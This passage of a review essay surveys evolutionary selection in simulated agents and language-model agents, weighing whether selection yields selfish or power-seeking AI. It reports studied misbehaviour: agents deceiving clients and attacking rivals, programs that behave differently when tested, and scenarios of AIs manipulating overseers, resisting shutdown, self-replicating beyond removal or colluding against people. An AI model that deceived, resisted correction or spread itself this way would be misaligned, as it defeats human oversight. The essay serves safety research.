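*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence of altruism in a simulated world without a fitness score. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a grid of 10,000 squares where plants grew. A small three-layer network controlled each agent. Its weights stayed fixed during the agent's life, and offspring inherited a copy of them with random noise added.

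An adult gained 20 units of energy from a plant and used 30 to produce an offspring. An agent could also transfer 20 units to a neighbor with a feed action, so one feeding took two thirds of the energy a parent needed to produce another offspring. The parent received no reward for feeding its young, but they carried nearly the same weights as the parent.

Offspring began life with 65 units of energy and could not reproduce for their first 100 time steps. One that acted at every step would use 110 units in that time, so it needed to eat at least three plants to survive. If it got only half the energy from each plant, it needed five. The researchers made life harder for the young by reducing the energy they got from plants and by making their attempts to eat or move fail more often. They ran 20 simulations of 500,000 time steps at each setting.

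Feeding was more common in worlds where it did more to extend the lives of the young, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and it was also more selective for the agents' own offspring. The researchers measured selectivity by comparing how often agents fed their own offspring with how often they happened to face them, so the result doesn't simply reflect parents and young being close together. Differences in the benefit accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding (on a logarithmic scale). The amount of feeding was much more strongly linked to its selectivity.

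The estimate of the benefit compares the lifespans of agents that others fed in infancy with those of agents that nobody fed. An infant that dies early has less time to be fed, so some of the apparent benefit may come from survivors having had more chances to receive food.

The team then tested what kept the help within families. In one version, agents could no longer recognize their own offspring, and in another, offspring appeared at random places instead of next to their parents. Both changes weakened the links between benefit and feeding, but random birthplaces weakened them more. In Avida, living among relatives had not been enough to sustain indiscriminate help. In this simulation, agents could still tell infants from adults, and young agents stood to gain more from food than their parents lost by giving it.

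This is a stronger case than Waibel's in one respect, because the value of helping followed from hunger, age and distance instead of being set directly by the researchers. But the researchers did provide the feed action and the ability to recognize offspring, so mutation only had to link the two.

Agents can also help those linked to them by learning rather than by descent. A 2025 review, *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, reports that robots that learn from one another can give up some of their own chances of survival to help the robots with which they share information. AI agents that copied useful behavior from one another might likewise come to favor the agents they copied and the agents that copied them.

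### Evolving what an agent finds rewarding

Many AI agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which a network adjusts its weights to earn more reward. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) let part of that reward evolve. Each learner received points from a game plus an internal reward, which a tiny second network calculated from how well all the players had recently done. Depending on the second network's weights, another player's success could strengthen or weaken whatever the learner had just done.

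Groups of five learners, drawn from a population of 50, played two games. In Cleanup, apples grew only if someone left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earned nothing. In Harvest, apples grew back only if players left some on the trees nearby. In both games, a player did best by taking apples while others cleaned the water or left apples unpicked.

The researchers changed how players met and how they assigned and scored the reward networks:

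| Partners | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | No net reward in Cleanup, overharvesting in Harvest |
| Random | Each player's own, scored on that player's points | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| Similarly cooperative | None | No better than random partners |
| Similarly cooperative | Each player's own, scored on that player's points | Very good in both |
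| Random | One for the whole group, scored on the group's points | Very good in both |

When partners were random and each player had its own reward network, the networks tended to evolve selfishly. In Harvest, these players also fined one another more than players with a shared network did. Each fine took 1 point from the player who imposed it and 50 from the target.

Grouping cooperative players together changed this, because players whose reward networks made them cooperate then played with other cooperators. But the software needed a reliable measure of cooperation to form the groups. In Cleanup, it counted how often each player had cleaned in the previous game.

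The shared reward network needed no such measure. The networks that controlled the players' actions still competed on individual points, while the reward networks competed on the points of whole groups. In Cleanup, the successful reward networks rewarded the learner when other players received rewards. Wang and colleagues changed both which players used each reward network and how the network was scored, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sharing a network from that of scoring it by the group's points. Every player also knew the others' rewards exactly, which real agents usually wouldn't.

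### What the agents inherited

The experiments differ in what selection could change:

| Experiment | What was inherited | Fitness | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floreano and colleagues | 30 weights | Experimenter-defined | 10 inputs and 3 outputs |
| Waibel and colleagues | 33 weights | Experimenter-defined | 6 inputs, 3 hidden neurons and 3 outputs |
| Polyworld | Body traits, brain layout and learning rates | Implicit once self-sustaining | Up to about 200 neurons |
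| JaxLife | All weights | Implicit | Attention and memory |
| Taylor-Davies and colleagues | All weights | Implicit | Three layers |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward network, learned weights and learning settings | Experimenter-defined | 2 hidden neurons for rewards, and a larger network for actions |

Even the larger networks in these experiments are tiny compared with language models, which have billions of weights. Their small size makes the misleading signals more striking, because the robots produced them without planning or any understanding of other robots. It also limits what we can predict from the experiments about more capable agents. Such agents might find better ways to cheat, but their partners might also be better at noticing and refusing to deal with them.

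What agents inherit matters as much as size. The Lausanne robots could not learn, so each behavior had to evolve through changes to their weights over many generations. Wang's agents learned during their lives, so a small inherited change in what rewarded them could redirect everything they learned afterwards.

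## Selection experiments with language-model agents

Since 2024, several teams have put language-model agents under selection by varying their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. A model's behavior depends heavily on its system prompt, so two agents that run the same model can act quite differently, and a researcher can mutate a copy of an agent by rewriting a few sentences. Evolving the model's billions of weights instead would be very expensive.

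### What a test of selection needs

Lewontin's conditions still apply. The agents must differ in a trait that their copies inherit, and that trait must cause some agents to leave more copies than others. A convincing experiment also needs a neutral control, which matters even more for language-model agents than it did for digital organisms.

One reason is that a language model already has habits from its training, so agents may share, lie or attack in the first round, before any selection. The other is that a language model often produces the mutations too, by rewriting the parent's instructions. In Avida, a mutation swapped one instruction for another at random. A language model may consistently make prompts longer or more careful, which moves the population in that direction regardless of which agents survive. This is called mutation bias, and it belongs to the second term of the Price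 equation, the effect of imperfect copying.

| Cause of a behavior | At the start | With random survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Habit from training | Already common | Stays common |
| Biased mutation | May be rare | Still spreads |
| Selection | May be rare | Spreads only by chance |

### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that meets all three requirements. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To create its replacement, the software picked one of the five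 most profitable survivors at random, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote that agent's prompt "with variation".

The team ran ten populations under each of three sets of rules:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units.
- In the token market, errors cost nothing, but the agent paid one unit for each token it wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)
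- In the neutral control, there was no money. Two random agents left each round, and mutated copies of other random agents took their places.

The agents never learned the rules, got no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds, so they could not work out a strategy. Any lasting change had to come from which prompts survived and how the model rewrote them.

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
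|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Token market | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral control | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

Late in the accuracy market, the evolved prompts included "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market read "Silence is mandatory". The average agent in the token market was still losing money at the end, because it wrote 160 tokens and earned only 100 units.

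### Why accuracy collapsed when nobody penalized it

The token market had no rule about accuracy, yet nine answers in ten were wrong by the end. The reason is that the model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out its working, and the working takes tokens. Suppose one agent writes 400 tokens and always gets the right answer, while another writes 100 and always gets the wrong one:

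| | Long, correct answers | Short, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | Gains 100 per round | Loses 400 per round, bankrupt after three |
| Token market | Loses 300 per round, bankrupt after four | Breaks even |

Token use and accuracy vary together across agents, so selection on one usually changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was 0.78 in the neutral control, so the link came from the model, not from selection. Spiegelman's RNA lost its genes in a similar way, because they made it slower to copy.

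Pilgrim and colleagues chose this pair of traits because researchers already knew about the link. Other links may be much harder to foresee. The paper mentions that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in unrelated ways. That was an effect of training, but if such traits also vary together among agents, selection for one could make the other more common too.

### How much of the change was selection

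In the neutral control, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points even though survival did not depend on accuracy. This might be chance, since there were only ten runs, or it might be mutation bias, since a model that rewrites a short prompt may tend to add instructions to work carefully. Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market, so comparing only that market's first and last rounds could have overstated the effect of selection.

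The final accuracy of 94% was significantly higher than the 67% in the neutral populations. This control may overstate the effect of mutation in the accuracy market, because the neutral populations replaced two agents per round and the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average. The rise in token use in the accuracy market is less certain, because the difference between its 443 tokens and the neutral populations' 383 could easily be due to chance.

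The token market gives the clearest result. It replaced agents almost exactly as often as the control did, but ended at 10% accuracy, compared with 67% for the control. If the model's rewriting pushed prompts toward careful work, selection overcame that push.

Family trees also provide evidence of selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the neutral runs, where an average of 6.7 founding lineages survived. Mutation bias can't explain this difference, because it affects the copies' traits but not which agents get copied.

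### Why these agents could not exploit one another

Pilgrim and colleagues write that the behavior of the useless agents that wrote little resembles selfish behavior as Hendrycks describes it. The resemblance is only partial, because writing less helped an agent get copied but took nothing from other agents. Each agent's balance depended only on its own answers. Agents could not trade, communicate or steal, so cheats and parasites could not have evolved.

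The imaginary customer lost out, paying 100 units each for answers that were usually wrong. Badly chosen scores misled users of genetic algorithms in much the same way. In the example above, a fine of more than 300 units per error would make the long, correct answers the better choice even with the charge for tokens. The team did not test a market that priced both traits, and it used only one language model and one kind of task.

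The experiment therefore shows that selection can change language-model agents quickly and can remove something people want without anyone intending it. To find out whether selection makes agents exploit one another, researchers have to let them interact.

### Generosity and reputation in the donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), an early experiment of this kind, used models that companies have since replaced. Twelve agents played a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could not expect its partner to repay it. But donors saw what share of its resources their partner had given in the previous round, and what that partner's previous partner had given before that. An agent could therefore gain by being generous if later donors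 rewarded its reputation, a mechanism biologists call indirect reciprocity.

After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and modified them to make their own. This went on for ten generations, with five runs for each model:

| Model | Change in cooperation over ten generations |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose strongly in three runs, failed to develop in two |
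| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Little change on average, with several rises followed by crashes |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs |

The same selection rules led to different results depending on the model. Small differences at the start may also have mattered. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

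Vallinder and Hughes then let donors punish a partner, destroying two of the partner's units for each unit they spent. Claude agents rarely punished, but they ended up richer on average than without the option. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

There is some evidence that selection favored generosity among Claude agents and stinginess among GPT-4o agents. In six generations of the best Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted, compared with only two generations of the best GPT-4o run. But selection may not be the whole explanation, because Vallinder and Hughes also noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and that new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

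A bias of this kind could produce the whole trend. Suppose agents start by giving 50%, six random agents survive each generation, and each new agent gives five percentage points more than the survivors. The average rises by 2.5 points per generation and reaches 72.5% in the tenth. The average would rise even if selection favored stingier agents, as long as selection lowered it by less than 2.5 points per generation.

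The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it had no neutral control, such as a run in which six randomly chosen agents survived each generation and passed on their strategies in the same way. The agents were also told that the best half would survive and that their goal was to maximize their resources, so some of their behavior may have been deliberate strategy.

### Users who imitate successful users

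*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* avoids mutation bias by keeping the language models out of the mutation step. Each of its 512 simulated users had a choice of model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude ("Collective" or "Selfish"), both of which other users could copy. Before the simulation, each model wrote 512 strategies, as short computer programs, for each attitude in each game.

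After each generation of games, every user decided whether to copy one random peer's model and attitude. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time. If the peer's payoff was higher by a fifth of the possible range, the chance rose only to 55%. Each trait also had a 0.25% chance of mutating to a random alternative. Neither copying nor mutation favored either attitude in itself, so without selection each attitude would have averaged about half the population.

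The researchers ran 100 simulations of 2,000 generations for each game and group size. In the public goods game, the software doubled all contributions and split them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone earned a bonus if at least half the group contributed. In the common pool game, users harvested a resource that grew back only if enough remained. In the table, welfare ranges from 0%, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100%, the highest.

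| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In large groups, selection clearly favored the Selfish attitude, and nearly everyone ended up worse off. This is partly because a user in the public goods game gets back half of what they contribute in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64.

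The paper suggests that group selection protected cooperation in small groups, since a group of four is more likely to consist entirely of Collective users. But random grouping alone would not protect a strategy that always contributed. Many of the strategies responded to how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so a kind of reciprocity probably helped too.

A population can consist mostly of agents instructed to be selfish and still do almost as well as possible. When the researchers made users more sensitive to differences in payoff, 87% of the users in small common pool groups ended up with Gemini and the Selfish attitude. Welfare in these populations rose to 94%, because Gemini's Selfish strategies mostly managed the resource well when groups were small.

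Selection in this experiment acted only on strategies the models had already written, so it could not produce a new way to cheat or a new defense against cheating.

### Moral types in a simulated tribe

A simulation of early human societies gave the opposite result for selfishness. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, had language-model agents gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and reproduce. A prompt gave each agent one of four moral types. Universal agents cared about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who cared in return, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. Offspring inherited their parents' type without mutation. Each run began with two agents of each type, and the table counts the runs in which a type still had living members after 80 steps:

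| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The selfish type survived in only 4 of the 20 runs. It failed partly because hunting was safer in groups and other agents avoided selfish ones. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked each other, reasoning that another selfish agent would never help them.

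However, the researchers also defined selfish agents as parents that never care for their young, and offspring in this world start with so little health that they usually need food from a parent. That alone would put selfish agents at a disadvantage. With only two founders of each type, chance could also eliminate some types, and the main comparison has no neutral control for estimating how often this would happen. The result is better evidence about this version of selfishness in this world than about selfish agents in general.

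### Language models that build their own offspring

In all the experiments so far, outside software copied the agents. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied tiny language models that take part in their own reproduction. The genome is a text that contains a computer program. The program builds a new language model and trains it to write out the same text. The program in the new model's text then builds the next model, and so on. Because a language model picks each character with some randomness, it sometimes makes mistakes, which serve as mutations.

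In the first version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, but every mutation was fatal, since almost any error breaks a program. Hintze therefore added 48 lines that adjusted settings such as the size of the network and how fast it learned. Errors in these lines changed the model a little without breaking it. Hintze also lowered the new ancestor's copying accuracy, so that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies.

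A population of 100 such models then competed. Each received the same amount of computing power and used some of it for its own training and the rest for offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations, one that enlarged the network and one that made it learn faster.

Accurate copying was therefore the trait that spread. This is unsurprising, because most inaccurate copies could not reproduce. In an earlier run, the software had favored parents that used the fewest resources in training. A mutant that barely trained its network took 99 of the 100 parent slots in one generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

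Accurate copying can also stop evolution. In another version, models copied their weights directly and a line of code added random changes. In 12 of the 100 populations with the highest mutation rate, models evolved that inserted two characters into this line, turning the rest of it into a comment that the computer ignored. Their offspring were then perfect copies. This was an advantage because none carried a harmful mutation, but it left no new variation for selection to act on.

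Hintze did not test social traits. Each model ran in its own folder and could not read the others' files, so a parasite could not have used another model's code to reproduce.

The models were also very small, with at most about 1.2 million weights in the experiments on evolution. Hintze tried one generation of copying with a real language model of 600 million weights, training a new model on its output. After about two days on a powerful chip, the new model had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Copying the file of weights takes far less computation but produces an exact copy. If large models spread this way, selection would have to act on other differences, such as those in their prompts.

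### Aggression and deception without selection

Some studies use the language of evolution but do not select among inherited variants. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) put agents on a grid where they could find energy, share it, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell agents to survive. When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced without being told to. However, parents and offspring ran the same model with the same general instructions, so there were no inherited differences in strategy for selection to act on.

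In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50% each, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared energy in 83%. Judging by the percentages, each model appears to have had only six trials. When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%.

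Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behavior to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. If the GPT-4o agents had been the first generation of an evolving population, most would have attacked before selection could have changed them. An observer who saw only the last generation might have wrongly concluded that selection had made them violent.

Such habits can also change with the environment in ways that look like adaptation. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how much food agents needed each turn. The agents completed 29 trades at a medium food requirement, 11 or 12 at the lowest and 8 at the highest. No game began with strategies inherited from an earlier one. Most levels were tested in only one game, so even this pattern is uncertain.

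Learning by a single agent can also resemble selection. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts by describing their abilities to a client that could not check their claims. After one session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions. The paper describes deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rivals cannot displace once it is common. But no agent left copies, so no strategy could displace another.

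Most of the deception was present before any rewriting. At that stage, the six models made at least one deceptive claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, although their instructions didn't mention deception. After rewriting, the range was 90% to 98%. But the agents won far more often after rewriting. GPT-5's share of wins, for example, rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%.

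Ying and colleagues told agents to favor honest strategies when rewriting their own instructions. With this guidance, Gemini won every contract but still made more than five deceptive claims per session, as counted by an AI model. To test whether selection favors deception, researchers could copy the winners' instructions into new agents and compare them with a population that copied instructions from randomly chosen agents.

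## Whether a copying advantage implies selfish motives or power-seeking

If someone ran that experiment and deceptive instructions spread further than under random copying, deception would have a copying advantage. But the result would not show that the agents wanted more copies of themselves, or wanted anything else for their own sake.

A lecture slide from Hendrycks's course *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) calls self-preservation, deception and power-seeking "instrumentally useful for information propagation". The phrase could mean two things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. An agent might gather power because it has worked out that power would help it reach a goal, or because its ancestors happened to gather power and left more copies as a result, much as a flower's color helps a plant spread without the plant planning anything.

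### Kind motives that spread

Hendrycks summarized the 2023 paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in *AI and Evolution* (Dan H, 2023). A commenter called EJT objected that the argument confused two kinds of altruism. One is altruism in the evolutionary sense, which depends only on copying. The other, which EJT calls functional altruism, is behavior that comes from concern for someone else's welfare. Each can occur without the other:

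| | Does not lower one's own fitness | Lowers one's own fitness and raises another's |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | A parent cares for its child | A swimmer drowns while rescuing a stranger |
| Concern for oneself | A thief steals food and eats it | A babysitter works long hours for money and has fewer children |

The parent and the babysitter are EJT's examples. (EJT counts surviving children as part of a parent's own success. Researchers who count only the energy a parent gives up may call the same care altruistic.)

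EJT then suggested that people are more likely to keep and copy AIs that seem to care about human welfare. If so, real concern for people could give an AI its copying advantage, and natural selection would be no reason to expect selfish motives.

Whether such an AI would be selfish even in the evolutionary sense depends on who counts as "others". Suppose two models each have 500 of a market's 1,000 users, and the kinder one wins 100 users from its rival. It gains at its rival's expense, as any successful variant must when the total is fixed. If that makes a trait selfish, then selection favors selfishness almost by definition, and we learn nothing about how people will fare. Hendrycks's conclusion requires traits that spread at the expense of humans.

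A selfish AI could pretend to care. EJT replied that this would take patience, skill at deception and an understanding of its own situation, so people might be able to remove selfish AIs before they developed these abilities. The experiments give some reason to doubt this. Ofria's programs in Avida had none of these abilities, but they still behaved differently when tested, because selection had removed the programs that behaved the same way in the test as elsewhere.

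EJT also considered an objection based on the philosopher David Hume's "sensible knave", who is honest except when cheating pays. The objection is that such a selfish AI has more options than one that always plays fair. EJT answered that a kind AI need not always play fair either. If it expected a selfish AI to take over the world, it might deceive its makers and take over first. This answers the objection about fitness but is hardly reassuring, since people lose control either way.

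The last objection was that an AI that puts all its resources into copying itself will outgrow one that uses some of them for human welfare. EJT suggested that a kind AI could also put everything into copying at first and start helping people once the competition had eased. But until then it would behave just like a selfish AI, so selection could not preserve its kindness. When sharing gave Waibel's robots no net advantage or disadvantage, the amount of sharing drifted by chance. An AI's postponed motive to help people could also be lost by chance, although exact copying of software would slow this.

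### Whether intent matters

Hendrycks's paper already addresses part of this, because it uses "selfish" to describe behavior and not conscious intent. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle. The fluke first infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The ant dies even though the fluke has no malice. In the same way, selection could lead AIs to act as if they were trying to maximize their fitness, even if they had no such aim.

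This is a good reply about the harm itself. A customer who loses money to a misleading agent is no better off because the agent meant well. But Hendrycks also makes claims about motives. He writes in the introduction that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans", and in the paper's main scenario power-seeking agents "purposefully manipulate" the people who oversee them. The agents argue that off-switches are a needless liability, make themselves essential to power grids, and take on human traits so that people will feel compassion and perhaps grant them rights.

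A liver fluke has one way of steering ants, which its ancestors evolved over many generations, and it cannot devise another. An agent that did everything in Hendrycks's scenario would have to foresee that people might switch it off and find several unrelated ways to prevent this, including some that no ancestor had tried. Knowing what such an agent is trying to achieve therefore helps a great deal in predicting how it will act in a new situation.

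A copying advantage can't show whether an AI agent is selfish or seeks power, because selection acts on motives only through the behavior they produce. Three assistants could give the same helpful answers even if one cares about the user, another seeks approval, and the third reproduces patterns from its training without any lasting aim. People will copy them equally often as long as they behave alike. *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of the AI Safety Book textbook, accordingly predicts that "useful-seeming" models will spread.

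*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) modeled a related problem. Each "belief" in a population of models had two values, one for how well it did on an alignment test and one for its actual effects. Repeated testing could make deceptive beliefs universal in the population. For instance, if one belief scores 9 on the test but does harm, and another scores 8 and does good, selection by test score will favor the harmful one, even if no model wants to deceive its testers.

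*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which produces submissive and flattering systems rather than ones that want to dominate. It warns instead that chatbots will confirm users' unrealistic beliefs, and it cites cases in which this contributed to paranoia, psychosis or suicide. A flattering chatbot could therefore spread and do serious harm without any selfish motive or attempt to gain power.

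Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) describes a biological case in which choosers favor what is bad for them. Some women may prefer unfaithful men because the sons they have together may also be unfaithful and spread the women's genes more widely. The post discusses whether anything similar applies to AI models. An important difference is that sons carry their mother's genes, while copies of an AI don't carry the preferences of the customer who chose it. A customer's bad choice doesn't spread in the same way, and the customer can still change models.

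People may not favor the most self-sacrificing AIs either. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, found that language-model agents overcame this tendency when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically. This result is a reason not to assume that the most altruistic agents would spread fastest, although cooperating with an agent isn't the same as choosing to copy it.

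In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry doubts that language models deceive people in the biological sense. A moth whose wing markings mislead predators has no idea what it is doing, but genes for the markings spread if they work. According to Boudry, a deployed language model is different because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. That may be true of a single conversation, but if users prefer the versions that fool them, and developers build on those versions, deception does affect what gets copied. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* models a feedback loop of this kind.

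### Counterparts of power-seeking in digital evolution

Digital evolution has produced something like each of the things that a power-seeking agent acquires beyond what its task needs:

| What power-seekers acquire | Nearest counterpart in the experiments |
|---|---|
| Resources | Hyper-parasites in Tierra captured processor time, Z80 programs stole energy, and replicators overwrote their neighbors |
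| Influence | Robots lit up away from food and drew competitors there |
| Protection from shutdown | Programs in Avida passed a test that would have deleted them for copying too fast |

All of these behaviors helped the programs or robots get copied, but none involved a plan. A Z80 program steals when its processor reaches the STEAL instruction. It doesn't work out how much energy it will need later, and it has no other goal that the energy would serve. Even the programs that never stole reproduced by overwriting others. Most of these organisms also had no assigned task, so it makes little sense to ask whether they took more than their task required.

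The difference would show if something blocked the usual way of getting resources. An AI agent that sought power as a means to its goals might respond to a frozen bank account by borrowing a colleague's computer or persuading someone to lend it money. When a mutation breaks a program's STEAL instruction, the program stops stealing. Its descendants may acquire another method by mutation, as Tierra's parasites did when their hosts became resistant, but this happens over many generations, without any single program looking for alternatives.

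Another test would be to change the agent's goal. An agent that gathered money to cure a disease might also gather money to win at chess, because money is useful for both. This is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. An agent that can reason this way could seek power in the first generation, even without rivals. Selection might strengthen the tendency if the agents with the most ambitious plans left the most copies, but experiments with digital organisms can't test this because the organisms don't make plans.

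Selection might also weaken the tendency to hoard resources. Suppose each copy of an agent earns enough in a week to make one more copy. One variant spends everything on copying, so its numbers double every week. Another puts half its earnings into a reserve, so its numbers grow by 50% a week. Starting from one copy each, the first has 1,024 copies after ten weeks and the second has about 58. But if people then shut down every copy that can't pay for a new server, only the variant with reserves survives. Whether hoarding is an advantage therefore depends on how often such shutdowns happen.

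*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that even very advanced AIs might have no incentive to colonize whole galaxies, because each additional resource tends to bring less benefit than the last. This is plausible for agents that want resources for a purpose they can satisfy. It is less convincing where selection is strong, because a variant that turned every extra resource into more copies would still come to outnumber agents that stopped once satisfied.

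Boudry's essay also distinguishes two things that people call goals. Evolved animals have drives, such as self-preservation, that persist across situations, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. Boudry writes that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything. Natural selection could eventually produce AIs with drives of their own, but Boudry thinks this would take millions of rounds of reproduction in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich consider it plausible that aliens would be selfish and hungry for power, because they would have evolved.

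This weakens the inference from today's selection of AI products to AIs with animal-like drives, but it doesn't rule out power-seeking. As a reader commented under Boudry's essay, agents now pursue goals over longer and longer periods. An agent that spends several days on an assigned task could have reasons to acquire computing power or avoid interruption, even if it has no lasting drive and would sit idle afterwards.

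### Danger without selfish motives

Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled a 2026 paper *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Whether that claim is right depends on which kind of selfishness they mean.

The claim that a copying advantage doesn't imply selfishness is convincing if selfishness means a motive. Boudry points out that a virus can cause havoc without wanting to kill anyone, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Harm doesn't require great intelligence either. Boudry's Quillette essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate about AI risk focuses too narrowly on human-level intelligence. *Robot Evolution*, an article on the ethics of evolving physical robots, argues that robots with the intelligence of animals could do significant harm. Like ants and wasps, they might achieve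 together what none could do alone.

Rapid copying alone can cause harm, even without evolution. A program that starts on one computer and doubles every day will occupy about a million computers after 20 days. If a cleanup tool then removes 99.99% of the copies, and the hundred or so that remain have a heritable trait that protects them, they could number a million again in two weeks, and the same tool would no longer work. Evolution would have made the program harder to remove without any copy wanting to survive.

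The claim is harder to defend under Hendrycks's behavioral definition of selfishness. A program that fills other people's computers with its own copies increases its copying at their expense, so it is selfish by that definition, whatever its motives. But calling it selfish doesn't explain much about the danger, which is that people can't stop the copying and it uses resources they need.

Boudry finds it somewhat reassuring that biological parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that viruses often become less deadly. But in one experiment with the artificial life system Stringmol, most populations died out after parasites appeared. Selection can favor restraint in a parasite that needs living hosts to spread. A self-copying AI would be in a similar position only while it depended on people to supply its electricity and repair its computers.

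### Cooperation that leaves humans out

In several of the experiments, selection favored agents that helped one another. This cooperation would benefit people only if it included them or served their interests, and Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect either.

Suppose an AI agent can give up one copy of itself so that another agent can make three more. If the two run the same model and compete with agents that run other models, relatedness could be close to 1. Then rb − c is about 2, and the trait spreads. If the agent gives the same help to a human, relatedness is zero and rb − c is −1. If helping the other agent also ruins a human bystander, the bystander's loss doesn't change the result, however large it is, unless the harm leads people to switch the agents off or stop copying them. Avida's exploding programs did something similar when they killed unrelated neighbors to make room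 for their relatives.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests that an AI could cooperate with an unlimited number of other AIs, and that consulting humans would only slow them down. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents acted together to break into an outside company's systems. This shows that agents can cooperate against human interests, although selection did not cause them to do so in this case.

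EJT was more hopeful about groups of altruistic AIs. They might read one another's source code to keep selfish AIs out, and they would have reason to give any new agents they created the same goals. Clune's experiments support part of this, because altruism lasted in Avida when programs could reliably identify other altruists. But AIs could read a neural network's weights without learning its motives. A group that helped only agents whose code it could inspect would also exclude humans.

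*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* argues that evolving AIs would face the same pressure to cooperate as living things. That pressure can extend to cooperation between unrelated species. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the examples of gut bacteria, which help people digest food in return for a place to live, and gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves roam nearby even though the wolves could threaten them. Such relationships don't require kinship, but both sides have to gain something. Even mutual benefit may not be enough to favor helpful AIs, because, according to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, it gives them no advantage if their rivals gain just as much.

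Kindness can also extend beyond the relationships in which it evolved. Many people give money to protect whales, which will never repay them, and AIs that had evolved or learned to help one another might likewise care about humans. How long that concern lasted could depend on how much it disadvantaged them. In Avida, selection didn't sustain help that disadvantaged the helper and went to every neighbor, related or not.

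## How far selection on deployed AI resembles the experiments

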